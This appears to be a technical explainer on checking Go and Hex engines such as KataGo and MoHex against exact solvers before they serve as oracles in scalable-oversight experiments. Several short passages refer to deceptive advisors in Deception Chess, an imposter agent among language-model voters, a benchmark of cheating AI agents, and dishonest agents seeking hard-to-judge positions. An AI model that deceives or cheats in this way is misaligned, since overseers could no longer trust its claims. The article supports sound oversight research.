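# Checking strong game engines against solved boards before using them as oracles

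## Why an engine has to stand in for an exact solution

A game engine is a program that plays a board game strongly by estimating positions and searching ahead. An exact solver proves how a position ends when neither side makes a mistake. Go and Hex have both on small boards, but only engines on the boards people normally use.

Research on scalable oversight asks how a weaker party can supervise a stronger AI system. Some of its experiments use board games because every position has a right answer, and an experimenter who knows that answer can grade the supervisor. When solvers can't solve a position, experimenters use a strong engine as a substitute oracle, which means they treat its evaluations as correct. Whether that is safe depends on how often the engine is wrong, and the obvious way to find out is to run it on positions that a solver has already solved.

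### Game value and optimal moves

In Go, Hex and chess, two players move in turn, see the whole board and leave nothing to chance. Each position in such a game has a game value: the result, as an outcome or a score, when both sides play perfectly from there. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, defines it backwards from the end of the game. A finished position has whatever value the rules assign it. An unfinished position $p$ with legal moves $M(p)$ has the value

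$$V(p) = \max_{m \in M(p)} -V(p \cdot m)$$

where $p \cdot m$ is the position after move $m$. The minus sign is there because $V$ always takes the view of the player about to move, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call the result the minimax value. An optimal move is any move that keeps it.

A three-move game is enough to illustrate the rule. Black moves, White replies, Black moves again, and the game ends with a score in points for Black.

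| Black's first move | White's reply | Final scores open to Black | Value after the reply | Value of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3 or −2 | +3 | +1 |
| A | A2 | +1 or −5 | +1 | +1 |
| B | B1 | +9 or +4 | +9 | −1 |
| B | B2 | −1 or −3 | −1 | −1 |
| C | C1 | +5 or +2 | +5 | +4 |
| C | C2 | +4 or −6 | +4 | +4 |

Black moves last and takes the larger of the two scores on offer, so White picks the reply that leaves Black less. This makes A worth +1, B worth −1 and C worth +4. B can lead to the highest score in the table, but White can prevent that by choosing a different reply. The starting position therefore has a game value of +4, and C is the only optimal move.

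If only winning counts, A and C are both optimal because both win, and the three points that A gives up no longer matter. Takizawa likewise notes that in Othello, scoring by margin and scoring by result define different games with different optimal moves. Under win-or-lose scoring, a lost position is also useless for catching mistakes, because every move still loses. For this reason, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), who defined a chess error as a move that worsens the minimax value, left lost positions out of their data in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*.

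### Go, Hex and their engines

Two Go players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an intersection of a grid or passing. A full-size board is 19×19. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the group comes off the board. Another rule prevents endless repetition of the same position. At the end, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White also gets komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for moving second. The higher total wins.

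Two players play Hex on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells, traditionally 11×11. Each player owns two opposite edges, and they take turns placing stones, which never move. The first to connect their two edges with an unbroken chain of their own stones wins. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so Hex has no draws.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source Go engine that plays on many board sizes with a single network. MoHex is a tree-search Hex engine from the University of Alberta's computer Hex group. The group also maintains a separate program, Solver, for proving results.

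### The starting position and all the others

In Hex, it can be proved without a computer that the first player has a winning strategy on every empty n×n board. Suppose the second player had one instead. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would also win, which is a contradiction. But this proof doesn't show which opening moves win, or who wins from a position that already has stones on it.

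Takizawa lists this as the standard example of an ultra-weak solution. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the starting value against any replies. A strong solution gives the value and optimal play for every position that legal moves can reach. If only winning matters, a weak solution for Black in the table above could be "play C, then take +5 or +4", which requires no analysis of B. If an agent in an experiment plays B, the experimenter cannot use the weak solution to determine whether the game is now lost.

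This gap is awkward for oversight work because many of the positions it uses arise through mistakes, some of them deliberate. A weak solution can even be a poor guide right after an error. Takizawa points out that a strategy that guarantees a draw is still a valid weak solution if it misses a win that the opponent's last mistake allowed. An experimenter needs either a strong solution or a solver that can prove the particular positions that come up.

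Covering every position in the game tree takes far more computation than finding the value of the starting position. With $b$ moves in each position and $d$ moves to the end, an ideally ordered search finds the starting value after examining on the order of $b^{d/2}$ positions, while listing the full tree takes on the order of $b^d$. With ten choices per position and twenty moves, the search examines about ten billion positions, and the full tree has about a hundred billion billion.

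### How an AlphaZero-type engine answers

KataGo follows the pattern of AlphaZero, the program with which DeepMind reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, along with one number that estimates the final result. A Monte Carlo tree search then refines both. It grows a tree of possible continuations, usually one new position at a time, and the number of positions it examines before the engine answers is its visits. At each step down the tree, KataGo follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

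$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average estimate over the positions already examined beyond that move, $P(c)$ is the network's probability for it, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has visited it. The first term favors moves with high average estimates, and the second favors moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited. When the search ends, the engine normally plays the most visited move.

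Averages can mislead when there are few visits. In the small game above, the four endings after B average +2.25, compared with +1.25 for C and −0.75 for A, so a search that had visited each ending once would rank B first, even though it loses. More visits correct this, because the formula directs them toward White's better reply and B's average falls toward −1.

The search can take much longer to correct a wrong estimate for a move to which the network assigns a very low probability. Suppose one move has a network probability of 0.7, an average estimate of 0.55 and nearly all the visits, while another has a probability of 0.001 and an estimate of 0.50 from its only visit. By the formula, the search returns to the second move after roughly 11,000 visits. If that move is the only winning one, an engine running at 1,000 visits will probably miss it.

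MoHex came to use the same kind of search, but its early versions had no neural network. They scored positions by playing them out quickly to the end, with one local pattern as a guide. MoHex-CNN in 2017 and MoHex-3HNN in 2018 added neural networks. MoHex also discards moves it can prove inferior, so its answers rest partly on proof and partly on estimates.

Wu's network learns to predict win probabilities from games that KataGo played against itself. For each sampled position, training moves the prediction toward the side that won. A reported 90% therefore means roughly that the player to move usually won from similar positions when KataGo played both sides. With a half-point komi, however, the position's game value is either a win or a loss. The estimate can be wrong because the self-play games contained errors or because they included no similar positions. Search helps by averaging many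 estimates from later positions. When a line reaches the end of the game, the result there is exact, but few lines get that far early in a game on a large board.

### An experiment with an oracle

In the basic design, an experimenter picks a position. An agent, the stronger player, recommends a move or makes a claim ("Black is winning here") and may argue for it. An overseer, the weaker party, accepts or rejects the move or claim, or chooses between rival agents. The experimenter withholds the oracle's answer from both and counts how often the overseer is right.

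*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed a setup in which a chess player gets advice from a much stronger program, without knowing whether its makers built it to help the player win or lose. The chance of a hostile program is high enough that ignoring all advice beats following all of it, so the player gains only by telling good advice from bad. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a later variant with human advisors, a player facing the program Komodo 12 had one honest advisor and two deceptive ones.

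The experiment in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) relies on the chess engine Stockfish both to propose moves and to evaluate them. Four language-model agents, one of them possibly an imposter, vote on each move of a game, choosing from four candidates proposed by Stockfish. Each decision is measured by the gap between Stockfish's scores for the best candidate and the chosen one, and the main outcome is Stockfish's evaluation of the final position. Le Mercier and colleagues call Stockfish a "near-perfect oracle". This is probably fair for ranking four candidates that range from best to worst, because only a large misjudgment would reorder them. An experiment that depends on who is winning a close position needs a much more accurate engine.

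Experimenters want large boards so that the agent can be substantially more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of the two sides' capabilities and applies the model to four oversight games. With a gap of 400 Elo points and overseers arranged in a chain of increasing strength, success rates ranged from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate, and they fell further against stronger systems. A 4×4 Hex board has no room for such a gap, because a patient amateur can follow most lines to the end and check whatever the agent claims. On a bigger board, the agent can make plans that the overseer cannot follow.

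Exact solutions take too much computation on larger boards. By 2010 the Alberta group's Solver could solve all openings on 7×7 Hex in 10 minutes and all openings on 8×8 in 30 hours, but a single 9×9 opening could take up to a month. Exact results for the opening position stop at about 10×10 in Hex and 7×7 in Go, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, 2026) describes Go's state space as far too large for exhaustive search. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for cheating by AI agents, needed favorable full-board Go positions, so it checked twenty with repeated engine searches and replays. It notes that this was "not a proof of unique winning play".

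### Three claims about a strong engine

"KataGo is superhuman, so its verdict will do" runs together three claims:

- The engine beats all humans.
- The engine plays perfectly, choosing an optimal move in every position.
- The engine judges every position correctly, so that its verdict always equals the game value.

An engine can beat every human and still make many mistakes. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100 games of Go against an earlier superhuman program, AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. AlphaZero won 31 and lost 19 with White, and won 29 and lost 21 with Black. Under the rules they used, Go has no draws, so one color must have a forced win from the empty board. Whichever color that is, AlphaZero played it in 50 games and lost at least 19 of them, making at least one mistake in each loss.

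In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used an exact Connect Four solver to measure how far their own AlphaZero-style program was from perfect play. In 60 games against itself, the program chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time and made at least one error in every game. It did worse on positions reached by random moves, finding an optimal move in 33 of 56 (59%). Some of these misses may only have delayed a win, because the solver's score also rewards faster wins. Others changed the theoretical result, since the score in a sample game swung repeatedly between winning, drawn and losing. These percentages describe their program and are not direct evidence about KataGo.

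An engine can also play perfectly without judging positions correctly. It can rank the right move first in a won position and still report a 30% chance of winning. In a lost position, where every move loses, it can hardly fail to find an optimal move, whatever it reports. But a program with a correct verdict on every position could play perfectly by looking one move ahead and choosing any move that keeps the value.

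A Jane Street blog post on KataGo's development describes how badly a strong engine can misjudge a position. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, is to find the result of a huge, delicately balanced fight. Earlier superhuman programs, including KataGo, almost completely failed to analyze it correctly. The developers then trained KataGo for a week on 28 GPUs, with about 70% of the games starting from the problem. After this training, KataGo favored White by a point or two, whereas Black wins by three in the best known human line. Even then, some of its estimates were far too confident or not confident enough, and in some lines it needed at least tens of thousands of playouts (single passes of the search) to settle on what seemed the right move.

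Composed problems are extreme cases, but oversight experiments can produce extreme cases too. A dishonest agent does best in positions that are hard to judge, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs (2022)* showed that an opponent trained to beat KataGo can make it lose games that it rates as won. An experimenter therefore needs to know the engine's oracle error rate, which is the share of positions where its verdict differs from the game value, on the kind of positions the experiment will produce.

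## Choosing an exact reference and matching the rules

To measure that rate, an experimenter needs positions with proved game values, which several kinds of programs and tables supply. Some return only the winner, while others return a score or the number of moves to the end, so the choice of reference limits which engine errors a test can catch.

### What different references return

Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, graded learned game programs with two exact solvers. Their solver for 7×7 Hex returns only the winner. With it they could check a program's prediction of who wins from a position and catch any move that turned a win into a loss, but they couldn't rank two winning moves or two losing ones. Their Connect Four solver also returns the number of moves to the end of the game, so it can grade moves in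 lost positions by separating one that lasts twenty turns from one that loses at once. But a test that demands the fastest win will count a slower winning move as an error, even though the move doesn't change the outcome.

Boige and colleagues call the Hex solver a weak oracle and the Connect Four solver a strong one. These labels are unrelated to the distinction between weak and strong solutions, since both solvers accept any position on their board.

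In Go, a score is the most useful thing to have because the experimenter can use it to compute a move's regret, the number of points the move loses compared with an optimal move.

Endgame tables store the answer for every position with few enough pieces. Programmers build them backwards, starting from finished positions and labeling the positions one move earlier, and so on. Chess tables cover every position with up to seven pieces and hold both the outcome and a distance. The table used to solve checkers holds about 39 trillion positions. The method suits games in which captures empty the board. Hex boards only fill up, and Go boards mostly do, so a late position in either game can have a hundred stones, with an enormous number of possible arrangements.

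Go endgames have a different property that solvers can use. As Müller and Gasser describe, the board usually breaks up into several local fights late in the game. A solver can analyze each one separately and then combine the results. Adding up the local scores is not enough, because a player also has to weigh points against the initiative. Suppose Black is to move and two fights remain:

- In the first, Black gets 4 points by moving first and nothing if White does.
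- In the second, Black gets 1 point by moving first, and 10 more with another move there unless White answers. If White moves first, Black gets nothing.

Black's only optimal move is the 1-point move. White has to answer it, and Black then takes the 4 points as well, for a total of 5. If Black takes the 4 points first, White closes the second fight and Black ends with 4.

Combinatorial game theory gives exact rules for such sums. Müller found in *Decomposition Search* that ordinary search became impractical with about 15 moves remaining, while a solver that worked fight by fight handled endgames more than 60 moves long. For *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) built a set of such endgames and labeled each with its exact score and optimal moves. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) bring together tests of this type for chess and Go in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame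 Play*. These references give a tester both the exact score and the optimal moves, but only for positions in which the fights are independent.

Life-and-death solvers determine only whether a group of stones can avoid capture. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, took 106 problems on the 19×19 board from a well-known Japanese collection. Their better solver proved 83 of them within five minutes each by working out which part of the board matters to the proof and ignoring opposing moves outside it. In one problem, the solver saved the group with a move that the book lists as a failure because it secures less territory. Such a proof can settle an agent's claim that a group lives but not who is winning, so an engine that prefers the book's move there has not made a mistake.

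In another problem, the solver found a second valid answer that the book doesn't list. A tester who graded an engine against the book would have marked that answer wrong.

### How far the proofs reach in Go

*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) provides the most complete set of proved Go values. Kharma and Schintke released their solver, Sanko, in October 2026. Their results and earlier ones together give proved values for every board of up to 30 points with at least two rows, and for single-row boards up to 1×18. Eleven of these boards previously had no proved value under any rules.

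Sanko proves who wins at a given komi, so establishing an exact score takes two proofs, one with komi half a point below the score and one with komi half a point above it. On 5×6, Black wins at a komi of 3.5 and White wins at 4.5, so the board is worth exactly 4 points to Black. On 5×5, one proof is enough because Black wins at 24.5 and nobody can win by more than the board's 25 points. A tester can find the score of a mid-game position in the same way.

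| Board | Points | Value under positional superko | Value under basic ko | Search steps for the proofs | Time on one 192-thread machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 42 million | 11 seconds |
| 4×6 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 2.1 billion | 1.5 minutes |
| 5×5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.0 billion | 1.3 minutes |
| 3×9 | 27 | 5 | 5 | 15 billion | 9 minutes |
| 4×7 | 28 | 12 | 28 | 82 billion | 55 minutes |
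| 3×10 | 30 | 8 | at least 6 | 340 billion | 3.9 hours |
| 5×6 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 1.55 trillion | 18.7 hours |

The values are Black's winning margins, and they don't vary with board size in any simple way. Black takes the whole board on 5×5 but wins by only 4 on 5×6. An engine that does well on one small board may therefore face a very different game on another.

The work grows roughly tenfold for every two to three added points. Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6×6, with 36 points, would take at least 10<sup>14</sup> search steps, with 10<sup>14</sup> taking about 50 days on their machine. This is optimistic, since adding six points at the same rate of growth would take 100 to 1,000 times the work of 5×6, or between eleven weeks and two years at the speed of their 5×6 runs. Sanko would also need changes, because it identifies positions exactly only on boards of up to 30 points.

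The value quoted for 7×7 comes from human analysis, and no program has proved it. In 2009, van der Werf and Winands, in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, checked published human solutions for small boards with their own solver and found several wrong. On 3×7, for example, the accepted answer was a 5-point win, but the correct answer is a 21-point win. Their program also found the 5-point win when it searched 23 moves deep, and the result did not improve until it reached 39 moves and found that Black captures everything. An engine's evaluation can settle on a wrong value in the same way, so the opening books that KataGo produced for 6×5 and 6×6 do not count as proofs either.

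### Why superko slowed the solvers down

Most earlier Go values hold under a different repetition rule. In a ko, the players can take turns capturing a single stone, so without a rule the exchange could go on forever. The basic ko rule bans only the immediate recapture. Positional superko bans any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

*Solving Go on small boards* (van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk, 2003) solved the empty square boards up to 5×5 with a program called MIGOS. Van der Werf and Winands extended this to most rectangles of up to 30 points, using basic ko and special conventions for longer cycles. They avoided superko because it interferes with the main way a solver saves work, which is to prove a position once and reuse the result when other orders of moves reach it. Under superko, a move may be legal on one path and illegal on another, so the same stones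 can have different game values. Adding a superko rule increased MIGOS's solving time on 4×4 from seconds to 1.1 hours.

*Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports the first proof for 5×5 under positional superko. A solver can prove a win by finding one move that works, but to prove a loss it has to refute every move. The method estimates how likely each move is to work and how much effort a proof would take, then tries moves in the order that keeps the expected total effort low. Suppose the opponent has an 80% chance of winning after the first candidate and a 75% chance after the second. The solver will need the third candidate with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so it counts 60% of that candidate's estimated effort. The 5×5 proof took 5.25 hours with six processes on a laptop. Without either of the two estimates, it did not finish in 24 hours.

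Sanko did the same proof in 16 minutes with six threads. Some of that is better hardware, but most of it comes from a theorem about when a stored proof is safe to reuse on a new path. The proof still holds if:

- none of the boards that the winner creates in the proof has already occurred on the new path;
- every earlier board that made one of the loser's moves illegal in the proof has also occurred on the new path;
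- the winner has not lost a stone, on the new path, at a point that the proof counts as secure territory.

Boards the loser creates don't matter, because banning one only takes away one of the loser's options. On 3×7, reusing proofs under these conditions cut the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

A diagram of the stones therefore does not fully specify a Go position when testing an engine. The engine and the solver both need the full game record, or they may evaluate different positions.

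### How far the proofs reach in Hex

Hex has no captures and no repetition, so a position's value never depends on how the players got there. Solvers can also use theorems to identify connections that can't be broken and cells that can't affect the result. Randall and colleagues needed 94 million search nodes to solve 6×6 Hex with almost none of this knowledge, and 26 nodes with a basic version of it. This is why Hex has been solved on much larger boards than Go.

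People solved these Hex openings by hand before programs did. The talk *solving 10x10 hex*, by Pawlewicz and Hayward, lists hand-solved openings on 7×7 from 2001, on 8×8 from 2002 and on 9×9 from 2003. In *Playing and Solving the Game of Hex*, Henderson (2010) reported that the program Solver could prove every opening that people had solved, and most openings on 9×9. The computer Hex research group in Alberta finished the remaining 9×9 openings in April 2012. In March 2013, after 63 days of parallel computation, it proved that opening in the center wins on 10×10. In *Hex 2017*, Hayward and Weninger (2017) count two solved openings on 10×10.

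10×10 still appears to be the largest board solved. The group's page, last updated in January 2022, lists no larger result, and Randall and colleagues gave 10×10 as the record in 2024. No one has published a solution for the traditional 11×11 board.

These records cover only the first move. The tester has to run a solver on each later position, and the proofs take less computation as the board fills up. MoHex runs a solver alongside its search and plays perfectly whenever the solver finishes in time.

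### The 4×7 board under two ko rules

Someone who uses the older value of 4×7 as the reference will expect Black to win by 28. An engine that plays under positional superko and correctly gives the margin as 12 will then appear to be off by 16 points, and at any half-point komi from 12.5 to 27.5 it will also appear to pick the wrong winner.

Kharma and Schintke traced the difference by replaying the 31-move line that van der Werf and Winands had published as optimal. Every move in it is legal under superko, and it still ends with Black owning the whole board. They then worked backwards from the end, solving the position after earlier and earlier moves, and found that White has a better option at move 26. This is the position at that point, with X for Black and O for White:

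```
4   .  .  X  X  X  X  X
3   X  X  X  X  O  X  O
2   .  O  O  X  O  O  .
1   .  .  .  O  O  .  O
    A  B  C  D  E  F  G
```

In the published line White plays A2 here and loses all 28 points. White should play G2, which joins the stones on the right around a protected empty point, or eye, at F1. C1 is equally good, and every other move also loses all 28 points.

After G2, the natural attack goes like this:

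1. Black plays B1, and White connects at C1.
2. Black plays A2. White's stones now form one group, and its only liberty is F1.
3. White plays A1 and captures the Black stone at B1, which gives the group a second liberty.
4. Black would like to retake at B1, capturing A1. But this would recreate the board from before White's last move.

Both rule sets forbid the immediate recapture. Under positional superko, Black has to change the board somewhere else before retaking. The only legal points are A4 and B4, the last two liberties of Black's own group, and filling either one lets White capture the group. So Black passes, White passes, and the game ends with 14 points each. Under the MIGOS rules, a pass lifts the ban, and two passes straight after a ko capture do not end the game. Black passes, retakes at B1, captures the White group and wins all 28 points.

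Under superko, Black does better after G2 by playing A2. White plays C1, Black A1, White B4, and Black captures that stone by playing A4. Each side now has one eye, and neither can fill their shared liberty at B1 without losing its own group, a standoff called seki. Both players pass, and Black wins 15 to 12.

Separate proofs from the empty board show that Black wins at a komi of 11.5 and White wins at 12.5, so the value of the board is 12. The 3-point result differs from this value because Black can improve on the published line at an earlier move.

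The wrong reference also hides errors. In the position above, every White move is optimal under the MIGOS rules because each loses 28 points. Under superko, A2 has a regret of 25 points, but a tester using the MIGOS values would count it as optimal.

Matching values for the empty board don't rule this out. The 3×7 board is worth 21 points under both rule sets, yet van der Werf and Winands warn that at move 31 of their main line Black must avoid A3 and B3 if superko applies or two passes end the game. Either move would let White survive with the same kind of unanswerable ko. Among boards with known values under both rule sets, only 4×7 and 2×2 differ, but a test of positions with fighting and mistakes will probably be affected by the rule difference more often.

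### Settings to match before the test

The ko rule is the setting most likely to go unnoticed, but several others can also produce false errors in Go:

- **Scoring.** Sanko counts occupied and surrounded points, while Japanese rules count surrounded points plus captures. Van der Werf and Winands estimate that the two methods give results one point apart in roughly half of all games, which is enough to flip the winner when the komi is close to the game value.
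- **Dead stones.** Human players agree on which stones are doomed and remove them without capturing them. Sanko counts every stone left on the board as alive.
- **Passing.** KataGo scores the board automatically, but it has options that make it behave more like a human player. One, friendlyPassOk, encourages it to pass when the game looks nearly over, and this can cost points if the reference expects the players to finish capturing. As *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* notes, the command for playing KataGo against itself does not support these features, while the interface for playing other programs does.
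- **Suicide.** The Tromp–Taylor rules, common in computer Go, use positional superko but let players fill the last liberty of their own group and remove it. Sanko's rules forbid this.

Hex needs less care. The tester has to check which edges belong to which player and whether the engine uses the swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's opening move. With swapping, a winning opening is a bad choice because the opponent will take it.

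When an engine and a reference still disagree, the tester can run the solver under the engine's exact rules and step back through the line until the value changes, as Kharma and Schintke did on 4×7. Late positions take little computation to prove. No proof in their chain took more than a quarter of a million steps, and the whole chain runs in under twenty seconds. If the disagreement remains after this, it is probably a real engine error, provided that the solver is right.

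### Checking the solver

Nearly everything that makes a solver fast can also introduce a bug. Kharma and Schintke give two examples of shortcuts that are sound under basic ko but fail under superko. A standard test for groups that can never die assumes that their owner can capture any invading stones, but superko may forbid the capture. Solvers also often skip moves that fill a player's own eye, because such moves are normally pointless, but on 1×12 one of Black's winning lines under superko includes such a move.

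The main check on Sanko was a comparison with simpler, much slower solvers that leave out the risky shortcuts. These solvers can't solve a large empty board, but they can solve random positions near the end of a game.

| Comparison | Positions | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions on seven small boards | 10,808 | 0 |
| Komi set exactly where a shortcut declares a winner | 31,622 | 0 |
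| Late positions on the larger boards, including 4×7 and 5×6 | 28,033 | 0 |
| Plain exhaustive search on very small boards | 7,538 | 0 |

The second row is probably the most informative for its size, because it covers the cases where a faulty shortcut would first give a wrong answer.

They also proved some results again in separate runs. On 5×5, White has six distinct replies after Black opens in the center. They solved the position after each reply in a fresh process with nothing stored from earlier runs, and Black won all six. This guards against corrupted memory or a hardware fault, but not against a bug in the code, which would recur in every run.

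Finally, they injected 90,883 faults into about 23,000 solves and counted how often the final answer changed. Of the faults, 62,260 imitated the solver mistaking one game history for another, and none changed a result. The other 28,623 reversed the winner in a stored proof, and one changed a result. So a rare accidental fault is very unlikely to produce a wrong value. But a correct final answer is also weak evidence that a solver is free of bugs, since it can make thousands of errors and still find the right winner. The position-by-position comparisons are better evidence.

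Agreement with other people's programs also helps. MIGOS used a different search method, and its values match Sanko's on nearly every board that both have solved. Differences in their rules explain the exceptions. But outsiders could never check the older results directly. According to Kharma and Schintke, no code or proof data for MIGOS has been published, and the public version of Expected Work Search only handles boards up to 3×3. They released Sanko's source code with the command line and outcome of every run. In Hex, the Alberta group has long shared its solver's code, but MoHex comes from the same code base, so an error in a shared pruning rule would affect both the engine and its reference.

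Sanko does not write out proofs that a separate program could verify, so the only way to confirm one of its values is to run it again or write another solver. A tester who plans to rely on it can at least repeat the comparison with a slow, simple solver on a sample of the test positions, under the rules the engine will use.

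## Choosing test positions and measuring the engine's errors

Once the tester has a reliable solver that uses the same rules as the engine, they give the engine solved positions and count its mistakes. The result depends heavily on which positions the tester picks and what counts as a mistake, so a figure such as "98% correct" can describe a nearly perfect engine or an unreliable one.

### Running the test

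1. Fix the engine's version, network file, visits, number of threads, rules and every other option that affects its answers.
2. Draw the positions, and settle the list before looking at any of the engine's answers.
3. Run the solver on each position to get its game value.
4. Ask the engine for a move and an estimate of the result, starting each search from scratch.
5. Run the solver on the position after the engine's move. If the move has lowered the value for the engine's side, it is an error.
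6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 several times and average the results for each position.

Grading a move this way takes two solver runs. Listing every optimal move would take one run per legal move, or up to 49 on a 7×7 Hex board. Leaving out positions where the solver runs out of time makes the test easier, because positions that are hard to prove are probably hard for the engine too. The tester should at least report how many positions timed out.

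The repeats matter because a search on several threads can give different answers on different runs. Husna and Müller averaged five runs of KataGo because its results varied. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, ran the chess engine Leela Chess Zero on a single thread to make its answers reproducible. They also switched off a feature that abandons weak-looking moves early, since it changes how the engine distributes its visits. These choices suit a study of the engine itself, but someone who plans to grade an experiment with the engine on sixteen threads and default settings should test the engine with that same setup.

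The test must also use the same number of visits as the later grading. In drawn endgames with a queen against a rook, Leela's network without search chose a losing move in 2.0% of positions. With 400 visits the rate was 0.03%, and with 1,600 it was about 0.001%. A test at 1,600 visits would have understated the error rate of a 400-visit grader by a factor of 25. More search doesn't always help. In one endgame, the network alone ranked the winning move first, but searches of up to 1,600 visits chose a move that only draws. The engine chose the winning move consistently only from about 2,700 visits.

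### Six error measures

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the test positions and $m_i$ the engine's move in $p_i$. As before, $V$ is the game value for the player to move, and $\hat V$ is the engine's estimate of it. In a game without draws, $V$ is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a reported win probability $w$ corresponds to the estimate $2w-1$.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[-V(p_i \cdot m_i) = V(p_i)]$ | Share of positions in which the engine picks an optimal move |
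| Mean regret | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[V(p_i) + V(p_i \cdot m_i)\right]$ | Average value that the engine's move gives up |
| Mean absolute value error | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert V(p_i) - \hat V(p_i)\rvert$ | Average distance between the estimate and the game value |
| Oracle error rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{sign}\hat V(p_i) \neq \operatorname{sign} V(p_i)]$ | Share of positions in which the engine gets the result wrong |
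| Game error rate | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \mathbf{1}[z_g < V(o_g)]$ | Share of games in which the engine does worse than its starting position allows |
| Blunder rate | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[V(p_i) = V(p_i \cdot m_i) = 1]$ | Share of moves that turn a win directly into a loss |

The regret formula has a plus sign because $V(p_i \cdot m_i)$ is measured from the opponent's point of view. For the same reason, a value of +1 both before and after a move means the engine turned a win into a loss. For the game error rate, the engine plays $G$ games against a perfect opponent. $V(o_g)$ is the value of the starting position for the engine's side, and $z_g$ is the engine's result.

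Boige and colleagues use "blunder" in this narrow sense, while Anderson and colleagues use it for any move that worsens the result, including one that turns a win into a draw. The two definitions are equivalent in Hex because it has no draws.

The measures can give completely different results. Suppose we test three engines on the same 100 Go positions, and the player to move wins each one by 10 points with perfect play.

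- Engine A underestimates every position by 12 points, for whichever side is to move, but always picks the best move.
- Engine B estimates all 100 results exactly and gives up one point in 40 positions.
- Engine C also estimates all 100 exactly, plays perfectly in 98 positions and gives up 20 points in the other two.

| Engine | Mean value error | Wrong verdicts | Match rate by score | Mean regret | Wins thrown away |
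|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 points | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.4 points | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0.4 points | 2 |

Engine A always reports a 2-point loss for the player to move, but it still plays perfectly because a constant error doesn't change how the moves rank. Boige and colleagues measure regret separately from value error for this reason. Engines B and C have the same regret. C has a much higher match rate, but it is the only engine that ever loses a won game.

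Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) built something like engine A. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, they trained an AlphaZero program on tic-tac-toe until it played optimally against a perfect opponent, then checked its network's value estimates in every legal position. Many were wrong, and some confidently predicted a loss in a won position. The errors were worst in positions the program had rarely or never seen in training. Search had hidden the problem. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that the program played considerably worse when it chose moves without search. Experimenters who want verdicts from an engine should therefore measure its oracle error rate directly and not infer it from the quality of its moves.

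A low game error rate can be misleading too, because a perfect opponent isn't necessarily a difficult one. While the engine is winning, its opponent is in a lost position, where Boige and colleagues' Hex solver picks a move arbitrarily, not to make a mistake by the engine more likely. But their Connect Four solver delays the loss as long as it can. Games that the engine starts from a lost position can't count as errors, so including them in the total lowers the reported rate.

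### What each source of positions hides

In a position with 50 legal moves, 45 of which keep the win, a program that moves at random will match the solver 90% of the time. Anderson and colleagues call the share of legal moves that are errors the blunder potential, $\beta$. They found that a simple model fits human chess players fairly well. If a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given error, the player's error rate is

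$$\frac{\beta}{c - (c-1)\beta}$$

For strong tournament players, a $c$ of about 100 fit best. By this formula, they err in 0.25% of positions with a $\beta$ of 0.2 and in 8.3% of those with a $\beta$ of 0.9. In the data, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, erred more often at a $\beta$ of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Engines may follow a different curve, but they will also look stronger than they are on a set full of positions with many winning moves. The simplest safeguard is to report a random mover's match rate next to the engine's and to leave out positions where no move can be an error.

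The way the tester draws positions affects $\beta$ and much else.

| Source | What it mostly supplies | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Opening lines | Nearly empty boards, which the engine has seen often in training | Errors in later fights |
| The engine's own games | Positions that its preferred moves lead to | Errors in positions it avoids but an opponent could force |
| Random play | Lopsided positions with many stones in pointless places | Errors in close games between competent players |
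| Near-optimal play, with a solver making occasional random moves | Fairly balanced positions with a few mistakes behind them | Errors after many mistakes, or deliberate ones |
| Positions with a single optimal move | Hard decisions, along with some obvious ones such as forced recaptures | The error rate in ordinary play |

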